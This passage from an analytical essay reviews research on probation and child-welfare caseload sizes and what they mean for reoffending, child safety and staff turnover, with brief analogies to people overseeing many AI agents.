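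Catching a breach also achieves little if nobody can act on it. *Probation in the U.S* (1997) describes closer monitoring as only half of the problem, because frequent drug testing produced many positive results and most local jails lacked the space to hold everyone who failed. In the terms used earlier for meaningful oversight, these departments looked at and recognised a larger share of cases but did not stop a larger share.

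### The Oklahoma City trial

Jalbert and colleagues tested whether small caseloads work when officers use better methods, which they call "evidence-based practice". Officers assess each person's risk, concentrate time and treatment on those most likely to reoffend, and fit the treatment to the person's needs. They also use techniques such as motivational interviewing, a style of conversation meant to draw out someone's own reasons to change. The researchers screened more than two dozen agencies and ended up with three study sites.

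In Oklahoma City, 27 officers volunteered for the trial. The researchers randomly gave about half of them a reduced caseload, which averaged 54 people during the study, while other officers averaged 106. Many of the volunteers assigned a normal caseload then moved to administrative jobs, and too few remained for a fair comparison. The researchers therefore combined those who remained with the officers who had never volunteered. They then compared how much this group and the reduced-caseload group changed, a method called difference in differences.

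The calculation uses hazard ratios, which compare two groups' rates of arrest among people not yet arrested. Before the experiment, people supervised by the officers who would later get small caseloads were arrested for non-minor offences at 1.128 times the rate of everyone else. Afterwards, the ratio was 0.730.

change in hazard = 0.730 ÷ 1.128 = 0.65

Halving the caseload was associated with a 35% lower hazard of arrest. Over two years, about 35% of people with regular officers reoffended, compared with fewer than 25% of those whose officers had small caseloads. The result was statistically significant at six months, 18 months and two years, but not at one year.

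Difference in differences assumes that both groups of officers would have changed in the same way without the experiment, which is doubtful here. Regular officers took over the cases that the officers with reduced caseloads gave up, so their own caseloads rose somewhat, and several colleagues left. One regular officer told the researchers, "I am treading water." Some of the gap may therefore reflect worse supervision by the overloaded officers rather than better supervision by those with reduced caseloads.

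Day-to-day supervision changed fairly little. With half as many people, officers saw each person at the office 6.5 times a year instead of 4.7, and made 0.83 home visits instead of 0.55. Visits may have become longer, since officers said they could now schedule a full hour. Treatment changed much more, with 44% of the people on small caseloads having a record of treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems, compared with 17% of the rest.

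Officers with small caseloads also recorded a history of drug or alcohol abuse for 42% of the people they supervised, compared with 30% for the other officers. Assignment was close to random and average risk scores were nearly the same, so Jalbert and colleagues suspect that the officers with more time found problems that the others missed. If so, officers with about 106 cases were missing nearly three in ten of the substance problems that officers with 54 would have found. This is the closest the study comes to a miss rate, but it is rough, because the small-caseload group also had more people with a previous conviction or sentence (56% against 50%) and may have had more drug users to begin with.

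Smaller caseloads again came with more revocations for technical violations, but only among people who began supervision after the change. Of those people, 5.2% of those supervised by officers with small caseloads had their probation revoked, compared with 1.3% of those supervised by other officers. Among people who had started more than a year earlier, the rates were 5.4% and 5.5%. In focus groups, officers with small caseloads thought they might be catching more violations. They said they responded to violations faster, while colleagues with full caseloads dealt with whoever was in front of them.

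### Polk County and Colorado

Polk County, Iowa, gave each person a risk score and placed almost everyone who scored 21 or more under intensive supervision. Jalbert and colleagues compared people just above this cut-off with people just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. People who score 21 are probably much like people who score 20, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is likely to come from the supervision.

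The analysis covered 1,106 men under intensive supervision and 1,322 under the next level down, all with scores from 18 to 23. In the first six months, intensive supervision lowered the hazard of a new arrest by 25.5%, which the study's summary rounds to 26%. For property and violent crimes alone, the reduction was 45% at six months and about 37% over the longer follow-up periods. Revocations for technical violations did not clearly change, but the researchers warn that they could have detected only a large difference.

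The statistical evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for improvement but not for harm. The 26% reduction has a p-value of 0.037 on a one-tailed test, but about 0.074 on the more usual two-tailed test, above the conventional limit of 0.05. When the researchers compared only people who scored 20 or 21, where the two groups should be most alike, the reduction shrank to 15% and could have been due to chance. The main Oklahoma City result remains significant on a two-tailed test, with a p-value of about 0.036.

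The Polk County study tested the effect of giving a person about 1.7 times as much of an officer's time. It did not really compare small caseloads with large ones, because most officers supervised people at a mixture of levels. The figures of 30 and 50 cases come from the county's workload weights, which counted an intensive case as one thirtieth of a full-time job and a case at the next level as one fiftieth. Men under intensive supervision also entered a special treatment programme with four staff of its own, and the department reserved their cases for more experienced or better-trained officers.

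The researchers applied the same design to Colorado's four largest judicial districts outside Denver and found no reduction in new charges from the higher level of supervision. Most of their estimates pointed to an increase, but they thought the figures varied too much to show that closer supervision did harm, and they attributed any apparent effects to the large number of comparisons they ran. They had chosen Colorado because they believed it used evidence-based practice, but on closer study they found that it had let parts of the approach lapse. Three of the four districts trained officers in motivational interviewing only in the last year of a ten-year period, and the fourth didn't train them in it at all.

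### Whether methods explain the difference

From these results, Jalbert and colleagues infer that small caseloads reduce reoffending only where officers use evidence-based practice. Another possible explanation appears in the table's second row, which gives the extra face-to-face contacts each person received, counting office and home visits.

| | Oklahoma City | Polk County | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
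| Cases per officer | 54 against 106 | about 30 against 50 | not known |
| Extra contacts per year | about 2 | about 4 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Evidence-based practice | adopted a year earlier | well established | partly lapsed |
| Hazard of reoffending | 35% lower | 26% lower at six months | no reduction |

Colorado's officers gave people at the higher supervision level very little extra attention. In one district, those people had eight face-to-face contacts a year instead of seven and a half. Such a small difference would be unlikely to change anyone's behaviour, whatever the officers' methods. The Colorado results may therefore show only that a higher supervision level achieves little when officers barely increase their contact with people.

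Evidence from inside Oklahoma City also counts against the claim. Trained raters scored recordings of officers' meetings, and the officers whose style was closest to evidence-based practice had no better outcomes than the rest. Officers with small caseloads ended the year with only slightly better skills than their colleagues. There were so few officers that the researchers could have missed all but a very large effect. Still, if method were what made small caseloads work, one would hope to see some sign of it here.

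Besides the Gendreau result on treatment, two other sources give the claim some support. *Intensive Supervision Programs* links a programme's results to its philosophy and to how faithfully it delivers treatment. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Supervision and Intensive Supervision* calls the overall evidence conflicting, but finds supervision more effective when it comes with treatment and suitably trained officers. These findings concern what officers do with people and don't show that the same methods would fail with 100 cases, which is the other half of the claim.

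A proper test would need four groups, with small and large caseloads, each with and without the methods. None of the three sites had all four, because all the officers at a site had equivalent training. Jalbert and colleagues concede that drawing conclusions about the methods from "a sample of three seems unwarranted." It is easier to defend a weaker version of their claim, that a smaller caseload helps only if officers do something useful with the extra time. Similarly, going from 20 AI agents to ten probably would not help a person who has no better way of checking them than before.

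A later randomised trial in Philadelphia is less encouraging. Hyatt and Barnes (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision on the Recidivism of High-Risk Probationers*, compared 447 high-risk people under intensive supervision with 385 under standard supervision. After 12 months, the two groups did not differ in offending, but those under intensive supervision absconded more often and had more technical violations. Unless someone specifies in advance which methods a programme needs, advocates of small caseloads can blame any failure, including this one, on a lack of the right methods.

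This trial deserves more weight than any single site in the Jalbert study as a test of intensive supervision, since random assignment deals with most doubts about whether the groups were alike. It doesn't cancel the Oklahoma City result, which came from a wider mix of medium- and high-risk people and a large increase in treatment. The absconding is also a reminder that heavier supervision has costs of its own. Some of the people whom officers watched most closely ended up with no supervision at all. (A separate Philadelphia trial, which reduced supervision for low-risk people, bears on triage.)

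### The 50-case finding in England and Wales

HM Inspectorate of Probation, which inspects probation services in England and Wales, judged the supervision itself. This largely avoids the problem with breach counts, because an inspector can rate an officer's work highly whether or not the officer found a violation. Ball and colleagues, who work for the Inspectorate, draw on 3,308 cases inspected in 2018 and 2019 and on 1,972 interviews with staff. They conclude that officers with 50 or more cases are less likely to do high-quality work, but say there is no "magic number" for a caseload.

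The percentages behind this are in an earlier bulletin, *Impact of organisational inputs upon the quality of delivery (probation services)* (Kenton and Moore, 2020). They cover only the cases, about 1,900, in which inspectors had also interviewed the officer. The table shows how often inspectors judged that the officer had carried out the sentence effectively and that the work supported other people's safety. The last column shows the share of officers who called their workload manageable.

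| Officer's caseload | Sentence carried out effectively | Work supported others' safety | Workload manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90% | 66% | 88% |
| 21–30 | 86% | 61% | 68% |
| 31–40 | 85% | 61% | 57% |
| 41–50 | 79% | 54% | 50% |
| 51–60 | 72% | 45% | 40% |
| 61–70 | 72% | 47% | 30% |
| 71 or more | 68% | 37% | 23% |

Quality clearly tends to fall as caseloads rise, but there is much less reason to set the limit at 50. In the second column, the figure drops about eight points when caseloads pass 50 and about six when they pass 40. With 350 to 400 cases in each of these bands, sampling error could easily account for the difference. Officers with 50 cases or fewer carried out 84% of sentences effectively, compared with 71% for those with more than 50. Dividing the officers at 40 instead gives 86% and 73%, the same 13-point gap. In the safety column, the largest drop comes after 70.

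A threshold is a point beyond which things get abruptly worse. A gap between "above" and "below" is not evidence of one, because a steady decline would also produce a gap wherever someone drew the line. When Kenton and Moore controlled for other factors, they entered caseload as a plain number, which assumes a smooth slope. Each extra case multiplied the odds of a sentence being judged effective by about 0.99. On that estimate, if an officer's caseload rises from 50 to 70, the chance of a sentence being judged effective falls from 79% to about 76%, a much smaller drop than the gap in the raw table.

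Caseload also mattered in only one of their three statistical models. It dropped out of the models for supporting people to stop offending and for keeping others safe. In the first, the officer's opinion of whether the workload was manageable was a better predictor than the number of cases. This fits the distinction between caseload and workload, but officers whose cases are going badly may be more likely to call their work unmanageable.

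The largest doubt is that comparing officers above and below 50 cases is close to comparing two kinds of employer, with different funding, staff and cases. At the time, private firms called Community Rehabilitation Companies supervised most low- and medium-risk people, and the public National Probation Service supervised the high-risk ones. Two-thirds of the companies' staff had more than 50 cases, compared with 5% of the public service's. This implies that about 96% of the officers with more than 50 cases worked for the companies, while most of those with fewer worked for the public service.

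Kenton and Moore controlled for the person's risk level and the officer's grade, which removes some of this difference, but they don't list the employer among their controls. Inspectors judged sentences effective in 88% of cases with a high risk of serious harm and 71% of those with a low risk. So the people who got the best-rated supervision were also the ones whose officers had few cases. To separate the effect of caseload from that of the employer, the Inspectorate would need to compare caseloads within each employer.

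Inspectors also knew that their own organisation's guidance described caseloads above 60 as unreasonable, which may have influenced some judgements. The staff they interviewed mostly put the ideal at around 45, and one company leader said that people had regarded 40 to 50 as reasonable "since time immemorial." Officers, managers and the practitioners behind Burrell's American ceilings agree on roughly 50 as a professional norm. It may be a good one, but the inspection figures are not independent evidence for it. Caseloads elsewhere range from 4.7 people per staff member in Norway to 240 in Greece, according to Council of Europe figures that Ball and colleagues cite.

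### What the Inspectorate's review found

The Inspectorate also commissioned a review from Manchester Metropolitan University, whose researchers screened more than 3,000 papers and judged five strong enough to examine in detail. All five were American and reported better results with smaller caseloads. In Maryland, 32% of people reoffended where officers had about 55 cases, compared with 41% where they had 100. In a Connecticut programme where officers had 25 cases each, 8% of people violated probation, compared with 13% where officers had 100.

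The other results are harder to use. A second Connecticut programme took people who were about to be charged with a violation. Of these, 30% went on to violate, compared with an assumed 100% without the programme. Two of the studies looked at specialist mental health teams, whose officers had extra training as well as fewer cases. The RAND experiments are not among the five studies.

One of the five is the Jalbert study, and Ball and colleagues' summary mixes up its sites. Their caseload table lists Oklahoma City's figures, 54 against 106. Their results table lists Polk County's results, a 25.5% reduction in reoffending at six months and a later 36% reduction in property and violent crime (miscopied from 37% in the original). A reader would conclude that cutting caseloads from 106 to 54 reduced reoffending by about a quarter. That reduction was in Polk County, where the caseloads were 30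 and 50, and Oklahoma City's result was a 35% lower hazard. The summary leaves out Colorado, where there was no reduction.

Ball and colleagues write that violation rates were consistently lower in the groups with smaller caseloads, which surprised the researchers, who had expected closer supervision to detect more violations. Oklahoma City was an exception, with a revocation rate for technical violations of 5.2% in the smaller-caseload group and 1.3% in the comparison group. The lower rates in the other studies are still fairly good evidence that smaller caseloads reduce violations, because better detection would have raised the rates. But officers with more time may also have settled more breaches informally, which would have lowered the recorded rates.

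In every row of the review's caseload table, the comparison group's officers had 100 cases or more. The studies suggest that halving caseloads of 100 can improve a department's results, at least if the department also provides treatment. They provide little evidence on whether 40 is better than 50. Ventura and Polk County started from 50, but Ventura's small caseloads came with unannounced police visits and Polk County's with a special treatment programme. For a department that wants to go from 60 cases to 50, the main evidence is Kenton and Moore's slope, which predicts that the share of sentences carried out effectively would rise by about two percentage points.

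## Caseload size and child safety in child welfare work

Child welfare agencies usually have lower caseload limits than probation departments. The limits are supposed to give caseworkers enough time to protect children the agency already knows about from further abuse or neglect. But the research behind them mostly measures caseworkers' time and includes very little on what happens to the children.

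### Recommended limits

The best-known American caseload limits come from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), a membership body for child welfare agencies, and the Council on Accreditation, which accredits them. *Workload and Caseload Management* (Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness, 2018) lists both sets, and *Caseload Size in Best Practice* (Tittle, 2002) gives the CWLA's range for foster care. Some states also have limits set by law or by a court-approved settlement. The Arizona Auditor General describes those in Indiana and Illinois, and the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* contain limits dating from 1969.

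| Most cases per worker | Investigations | Ongoing work with families | Foster care |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWLA | 12 | 17 families | 12–15 children |
| Council on Accreditation | 12 open, 8 new a month | 15–18 families | 10 children |
| Indiana | 12 open | 12 families | 13 children |
| Illinois | 12–15 new a month | 20 families | 25 families |
| New York | 20 applications a month | 20 families | 50 children |

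New York allows five times as many foster children per worker as the Council on Accreditation suggests. Other limits are harder to compare because some count children and others count families. Former caseworkers in one survey had averaged 31 families with 43 children. At that ratio, a limit of 17 families would allow about 24 children.

The Council on Accreditation calls its caseload numbers "only a suggestion" and says each organisation should work out its own, according to guidance quoted in *Caseload Standards & Weighting Methodologies* (Chen, 2019).

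### How agencies derive the numbers

Tittle lists three traditional ways to set a caseload limit. An agency can ask experienced staff, time the work, or look at how many cases its successful workers have. Timing the work is the most common basis for a precise number.

The best-known example is *Child Welfare Worker Caseload: What's Just Right?* (Yamatani, Engel and Spjeldnes, 2009), a study of the children's services department in Pittsburgh. According to Chen's summary, the researchers asked 60 workers in focus groups to break a typical case into tasks and estimate how long each took. They then shadowed 34 randomly selected workers for a total of 5,600 hours, recording when each task started and ended. Finally, they analysed three years of records on more than 16,000 cases to see how many cases workers actually had.

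Lunch, training and similar activities left a worker about 118.3 hours a month for cases. Intake workers, who handle new reports, spent an average of 7.2 hours a month on each case, and family service workers, who handle continuing cases, spent 6.84.

intake: 118.3 ÷ 7.2 = 16.4 cases

family services: 118.3 ÷ 6.84 = 17.3 cases

The researchers therefore recommended at most 16 and 17 cases. On average, workers actually had 24 or more.

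These figures are hard to reconcile. At about seven hours each, 24 cases would take 164 to 173 hours a month, around 40% more than workers had. It seems more likely that many assigned cases got little or no attention in a typical month than that workers did so much overtime. If so, the shadowing measured only the time workers spent on the cases they got to. Tittle describes a similar practice, known as "banking" children, that a researcher found in California in the 1970s. When a foster child seemed to be doing well, the caseworker stopped making the required visits and used the time elsewhere. The child still counted towards the caseload, although nobody was checking on them. An overseer with 24 AI agents could likewise stop checking eight that had caused no trouble so far.

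The Pittsburgh limit also depends on how workers there happened to practise. The *Child Welfare Workload Study* from Wisconsin's Department of Children and Families found that ongoing work took 11 hours and 12 minutes per family and suggested a limit of 9 to 11 families. An older formula by Mills and Ivery, also described by Chen, allowed three hours a fortnight for a moderately demanding foster child. That covered an hour of contact, up to 40 minutes of travel, half an hour of paperwork and 50 minutes of consultation. With 75 working hours in a fortnight, a worker could take 25 such children.

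The table converts these to monthly figures and adds Pennsylvania's legal maximum of 30 cases, using Penn State researchers' estimates of how much time workers there have.

| | Hours available per month | Hours per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, family services | 118 | 6.8 | 17 |
| Mills and Ivery, foster care | 162.5 | 6.5 | 25 |
| Wisconsin, ongoing work | about 100–123 | 11.2 | 9–11 |
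| Pennsylvania, legal maximum | 114–120 | 4 or less | 30 |

Mills and Ivery allowed nearly as much time per case as the Pittsburgh study found, but reached a limit of 25 because they assumed workers could spend their entire fortnight on cases. Wisconsin's limit is low because its workers spent much longer on each family. Neither time study shows whether Wisconsin's extra four hours made children safer. Pennsylvania's legal maximum is nearly double the caseload that the time study in Pittsburgh, in the same state, found manageable.

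### How far caseloads exceed the limits

Actual caseloads have often been about twice the recommended size. Chen cites a 2001 report by the American Public Human Services Association that found average caseloads of 24 to 31 children per worker and individual caseloads of 10 to 110. In a later survey by the association, 15 states reported average caseloads for intake workers ranging from 8 to 76.

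Kim, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *Effective Workload Management in Child Welfare*, surveyed 1,244 caseworkers in a Midwestern state that had put the CWLA's limits of 12 investigations and 17 ongoing cases into law. About 16% of the workers exceeded the legal limit for investigations, and 61% exceeded the one for ongoing cases. The state counted each child as a case, so its limits were stricter than the CWLA's, and some of these workers would have met the original standard.

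National figures are difficult to compare with the limits. Edwards and Wildeman (2018), in *Characteristics of the frontline child welfare workforce*, used records on 139,921 American caseworkers and found that the median worker handled 55 cases a year. That worker would have about nine cases at a time, well within the limits, if each lasted two months, and about 27 if each lasted six months.

Average caseloads can also hide vacancies. Chen cites a warning that agencies sometimes divide their cases by the number of funded posts instead of the number of people in them. According to Gélinas (2025), 28 of 58 posts were filled in the service that assesses reports in Quebec's Outaouais region. At that staffing level, an official average of 12 cases per post would mean about 25 per worker. An organisation that counts unfilled overseer posts would likewise understate how many AI agents each person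 oversees.

The region's director told reporters that no case had been missed despite the shortage. But the agency can't know this, because it learns of a missed case only if someone later reports the child or the harm becomes obvious.

### Whether any limit rests on child outcomes

Research has not established how many cases a child welfare worker can be responsible for without jeopardizing safety. Tittle concluded in 2002 that the effect of caseload size on outcomes for children was uncertain. On its *Child Welfare Standards of Excellence* page, the CWLA recommends its standards to reporters who ask how many cases are safe, but Kim and colleagues wrote in 2019 that empirical evidence had still not fully established whether the CWLA's limits were adequate in practice.

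Two projects from the 1970s come closest to providing a caseload limit based on results. Both moved large numbers of children out of foster care and into permanent homes. The one in Oregon recommended at most 15 children per worker, and the one in Alameda County, California, at most 20 families. But both programmes succeeded for several reasons, and the Alameda evaluators thought that what workers did mattered more than how many cases they had. In Oregon, the most productive worker had from 3 to 56 cases at a time, depending partly on how many court hearings there were to prepare for.

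Discharge from foster care also doesn't guarantee that a child is safe. In a New York City study that Tittle cites, workers with the highest caseloads discharged children more often than workers with average caseloads. In most years, so did workers with the lowest caseloads. The researcher suspected that overloaded workers were forced to make decisions they would otherwise have put off. Some of those children may have benefited from a quicker decision and others may have gone home too soon, but both groups count as successes if success is measured by discharges.

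The Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness is more confident and cites growing evidence that high caseloads harm outcomes. It relies partly on a federal auditor who analyzed 27 reviews of state child welfare systems and found that high caseloads and other staffing problems hurt at least one measure in every state reviewed. This is evidence that understaffing does damage, but the analysis combines caseloads with problems such as poor training and can't show where to set a caseload limit.

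Kim and colleagues tested the 12 and 17 limits against workers' own reports. Workers over either limit had more than four times the odds of calling their workload unmanageable. Investigators over their limit also had more than four times the odds of having worked overtime in the past month. Kim and colleagues suggest that 12 investigations may be an adequate universal standard. But comparing workers above and below 12 doesn't show that problems begin there, just as the probation inspectors' comparison didn't establish a threshold at 50. About 86% of the workers had done overtime, so many within the limits must have too. The study didn't measure whether any child came to harm.

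The child welfare limits are therefore professional norms, some supported by time studies. None is a measured caseload above which children become less safe.

### Staffing and repeat maltreatment in Quebec

Esposito, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Workforce and welfare*, looked directly at what happened to children, using Quebec's child protection records from 2000 to 2017. They studied 720,681 children whom the system first evaluated in those years. About a quarter later had another investigation that substantiated maltreatment, meaning the worker concluded it had happened.

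For each area and year, the researchers compared the number of workers who evaluated reports with the number of children living there. They used a multilevel model, which accounts for children in the same area sharing an agency and circumstances. After controlling for how deprived each area was, they found that children in areas with fewer workers per child were significantly more likely to have another substantiated investigation.

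Adding staffing to the model reduced its residual variance, the variation it could not explain, by 28.5%. This suggests that staffing accounts for a fair amount of that variation, most likely between areas, but it doesn't mean that better-staffed areas had 28.5% less repeat maltreatment. The figure also can't be used to calculate how many children an extra worker would protect.

The study also doesn't test a caseload limit, because it counts workers per child in the population, not cases per worker. If two areas have the same number of workers per child but one gets twice as many reports per child, each worker there has twice as many cases to evaluate. Although the study controlled for deprivation, areas with more troubled families may still find it harder to recruit staff.

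However, the most obvious measurement error would weaken the finding. If overstretched workers missed more repeat maltreatment, areas with fewer workers would have recorded less of it, but they recorded more. Hurried workers may have misjudged the first report or closed the case too soon, so that the child came back into the system. That explanation is a guess, and Esposito and colleagues call for more research into the mechanism. The finding is the best evidence here that thin staffing leaves children less safe, but the study is observational.

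### How accurately caseworkers judge risk

More time with each family helps only if workers can recognise which children are in danger. Dorsey, Mustillo and colleagues (2008), in *Caseworker assessments of risk for recurrent maltreatment*, tested whether they can, using a national survey of American families whom agencies had investigated. For 2,139 cases of reported physical abuse or neglect in which the child had stayed at home, they compared the caseworker's rating of the risk of further maltreatment with whether anyone made another report over the following 18 months.

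Caseworkers' risk ratings were "only slightly better than guessing" at predicting a later report. Caseworkers gave most weight to problems with the parents and to earlier reports, but few of the factors they relied on were associated with a later report. Their low-risk ratings were more accurate, mainly because most families had no later report.

The study probably makes caseworkers look somewhat worse than they are. It left out children whom agencies had placed elsewhere, who presumably included many of those in the most obvious danger. A worker who correctly rated a family as high risk may also have arranged help that prevented another report, and the rating would then count as an error. Still, the caseworkers had investigated the families themselves, and halving their caseloads probably would not have made their ratings reliable. Many agencies now give workers structured risk tools, partly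 for this reason.

In *Risk of Future Maltreatment*, Lwin, Filippelli and colleagues (2022) examined whether caseload affects such judgements, using 1,729 Canadian investigations by 419 workers from 2008. In these cases, something such as a parent's drug use suggested that the child might come to harm, but nobody had alleged a specific incident. Workers with more than 18 cases had 1.92 times the odds of concluding that the child was at significant risk, compared with workers with smaller caseloads. If workers with smaller caseloads reached that conclusion for 20% of children, those with more than 18 cases would reach it for about 32%.

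That is the opposite of what one would expect if overloaded workers overlooked danger. But the study measured only workers' conclusions and could not establish whether they were right. Lwin and colleagues suggest that thorough workers may both find more risk and build up a backlog, or that managers may give the most effective workers more and harder cases. Stress could also play a part. In an experiment they cite, people under more stress gave higher risk ratings.

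The finding is also fragile. Before the researchers adjusted for other factors, workers with more than 18 cases didn't differ significantly from the rest. They also found no significant effect using cut-offs of 9 or 13 cases. Other studies they cite had mixed results, with one linking high caseloads to closing more cases and another to passing more families on for continued services. *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker’s Environment Influence Their Decision-Making*, a systematic review of decisions about neglect, calls the evidence on individual workers relatively scarce and inconclusive.

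About 30% of the variation in these judgements was between workers, even after adjusting for the families' circumstances and for worker characteristics such as education and experience. Lwin and colleagues advise caution about the exact figure. But if it is roughly right, what happened to a family depended considerably on which worker it got, and a caseload limit wouldn't change that.

### Staff turnover

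High caseloads could also harm children by leading caseworkers to quit. *Influence of Public Child Welfare Caseworker Turnover on Child Safety Decision-Making* (2026) points out that caseworkers decide whether an allegation is substantiated, whether a family needs further services and whether to remove the child. When a caseworker leaves, someone who has never met the family may have to make these decisions.

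Turnover is high, but it is less clear that caseloads are the cause. Edwards and Wildeman found that the median caseworker had been in the job for about 1.8 years, and that in the median state between 14% and 22% of caseworkers left each year. In a survey of former workers that Chen cites, 66% gave a heavy caseload as a main reason for leaving. Yet personnel data tend to show that the people who leave had no more cases than average. A meta-analysis found a correlation of only 0.16 between workload and wanting to leave, which would account for less than 3% of the variation.

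According to *Factors affecting child welfare and protection workers' intention to quit*, a Norwegian survey, high workloads raised the intention to quit more among less experienced workers. An agency that replaces experienced staff with beginners and gives them full caseloads may therefore soon lose the beginners too.

When workers are absent or leave their jobs, their colleagues take over their cases. The Oregon Secretary of State (2018) found that the state's child welfare service lost the equivalent of 24 full-time staff, about 2% of its caseworkers, to family and medical leave alone, which moved more cases to people who already had too many. Vacancies raise caseloads further. If 20% of workers leave their jobs each year and each post takes ten weeks to fill, about 4% of posts are empty at any time and everyone else's caseload rises by about 4%. With turnover of 60%, which some agencies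 have had, the increase is about 13%. New workers also need time before they can manage a full caseload, so the true increase is larger.

At ordinary rates of turnover, however, the agency's loss of knowledge may matter more than the extra cases. The departing worker may have known, but not written down, that a mother's boyfriend was not supposed to be in the house. Knowledge could be lost in the same way when a new overseer takes over a group of AI agents. The agents' logs would be complete but wouldn't include which odd results the previous overseer had already looked into and why they seemed harmless.

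Several studies link staff turnover or changes of caseworker to worse outcomes. The Jordan Institute for Families' *Study Shows High Staff Turnover Linked to Maltreatment Recurrence* (2007) summarises research on 12 California counties that found more repeat abuse and neglect where staff turnover was high. The data covered more than 40,000 cases, but turnover was compared across only 12 counties, so a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern. The University of Minnesota's *Child Maltreatment Re-reporting, Recurrence, and Foster Care Re-entry in Hennepin County* (2022) recommended giving each family one consistent primary caseworker. QIC-WD's *Workforce Metrics Using Child Welfare Data* finds some evidence that continuity is associated with better outcomes, but notes that the field has no standard way to measure continuity.

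Families with serious problems would have more changes of worker even if the changes did no harm, because cases stay open longest when things are going badly. If 20% of workers leave each year, a family whose case closes after three months has about a 5% chance of losing its worker, compared with about 36% for a family whose case stays open for two years.

Zhou, McClanahan and Zhang (2026), in *CPS Case Intensity, Workload, and Outcomes*, address part of this problem by controlling for child and case characteristics. Using eight years of records from one state, they found that a caseworker's time in the job was associated with outcomes after an investigation. The outcomes they studied included referral to services, placement in care and repeat reports. A difference in placements could mean that experienced workers protect more children, or only that they make different decisions.

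### Why comparisons between caseloads mislead

Workers with many cases often have easier ones, because agencies assign cases that way. Tittle describes a weighting formula in New Mexico that allowed a worker 20 families if the aim was to return the children home, but as many as 50 if the cases took less time. A researcher who compared these two workers might find fewer crises per family in the caseload of 50 and conclude that large caseloads were safe. Zhou and colleagues propose an index for assigning cases by their expected intensity. It would probably make workloads fairer, but it would also make the effects of caseload and difficulty harder to separate in future data.

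An opposite bias can make large caseloads look more dangerous than they are, if managers give the best workers more cases and harder ones, as Lwin and colleagues suspect. Without knowing how an agency assigns its cases, a researcher can't tell which bias is larger. An organisation that assigns its riskiest AI agents to its most careful overseers would have the same trouble interpreting its incident records.

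Researchers also learn about repeat maltreatment only when someone reports it, so their figures have the same weakness as counts of probation breaches. If workers with large caseloads visit less often and notice less of the harm, their records can look no worse than their colleagues' even when more children are hurt.

How often maltreatment seems to recur also depends on what researchers count. ASPE, a research office in the US health department, distinguishes a repeat report from recurrence, in which an agency finds that the child was a victim again. It notes that most children referred to child protection have contact with it only once. But *Lifetime rates and types of subsequent child protection system contact* followed Californian children born in 2000 whose first investigation was for neglect, and found that 64% were referred again before they grew up, including over 80% of those first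 investigated as infants. Many of these referrals may have been unfounded, and some children with no further referral may have suffered harm that nobody noticed. A caseload study could reach different conclusions depending on whether it counts referrals or confirmed maltreatment.

Studying chance changes in workload would remove much of the first bias. When a colleague goes on parental leave, for example, the remaining investigators get more cases for reasons unrelated to the families reported that month. Researchers could compare the investigations and removals from those months with the same investigators' work in ordinary months. Such studies appear to be rare in child welfare, and none of the research described above did this. The reason for the leave would also matter, because stress-related leave is most likely in offices that are already in trouble. The Oregon auditors heard that six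 caseworkers in Portland were on such leave in a single month.

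## How overloaded overseers miss warning signs

To see how an overseer with too many cases misses the one that matters, it helps to follow a single warning sign through the three conditions for meaningful oversight: looking, recognising and acting in time. Comparing caseloads can show whether outcomes get worse as the number grows, but not how a sign gets missed.

Suppose 100 cases are going wrong. Overseers look at half of them, recognise the problem in 70% of those, and act in time on 80% of the problems they recognise:

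0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28

Suppose AI agents produce 100 failures. Their overseers look at 50% of them, notice something wrong in 70% of those, and recognise 80% of the problems they notice in time to stop them. They stop 28 failures. Of the other 72, they never look at 50, see nothing wrong in 15, and recognise seven too late. If overload lowers each rate by a fifth, to 40%, 56% and 64%, they stop only about 14, half as many. A manager who measured only one stage would see a decline of a fifth, and could miss how much damage overload was doing.

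Improving the weakest stage usually helps most. Looking at 60% of cases instead of 50% would stop about 34 failures. Raising recognition by ten percentage points would stop 32, and raising timeliness by the same amount would stop between 31 and 32.

### Looking less often

Officers with many cases see each person less, as the Oklahoma City trial found for both office and home visits.

The probation service in England and Wales has deliberately reduced contact with the people it supervises. According to the National Audit Office, overloaded local units have been allowed since January 2022 to pause some work so that staff can concentrate on high-risk people. In an average month of 2024–25, 46 of the 108 units were not doing everything that supervision normally requires. In April 2024, a scheme called Reset generally suspended contact during the last third of a person's licence, the part of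 a prison sentence served in the community. A year later, another scheme, Impact, began ending supervision after 16 weeks for people with a lower risk of reoffending and harm.

Reset reduced workloads, and officers used some of the time saved to meet more often with people who posed a very high risk. But probation officers in ten of the 12 regions still had average workloads above 100% of capacity, and HM Prison & Probation Service doesn't yet know how either scheme has affected public safety.

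Other agencies hold much of the information a probation officer needs. The police know about call-outs to an address, and children's services know whether they have worked with the family. Asking takes time, and officers often didn't ask. The Justice Gap reports that Justin Russell, then the chief inspector of probation, said officers were still failing to make "basic domestic violence and child safeguarding checks". Smaller caseloads would solve only part of this problem, because officers would still have to wait for the police to reply. In London, HM Inspectorate of Probation found that late and incomplete information from the Metropolitan Police continued to get in the way of risk assessment, even after the probation region had improved its requests.

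Inspectors found an adequate assessment of the risk of harm in 60% of cases in 2018–19 and 28% in 2024. (The match with the 28% above is a coincidence.) According to the National Audit Office, the 2018–19 and 2024 figures are not strictly comparable, partly because the Inspectorate changed which areas and units it inspected.

Workload is also not the only cause of the fall. Between June 2021 and December 2024, the share of people in the community whom the service rated as a high or very high risk of serious harm rose from 12% to 22%. Between March 2021 and March 2025, the share of staff with four years' experience or less rose from 28% to 38%. A new officer may assess a difficult case badly even with plenty of time.

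There is better evidence that the quality of probation work is low than of how far it has fallen. The Probation Service's own auditors rated 38% of the risk management plans they reviewed in 2023–24 as failing in significant areas. In its *National Inspection* (2025), HM Inspectorate of Probation examined 165 cases from all 12 regions and found that the work had contributed effectively to keeping people safe in 18% of them. The inspectors worked remotely from written records, so they would have missed anything that busy staff did but didn't write down.

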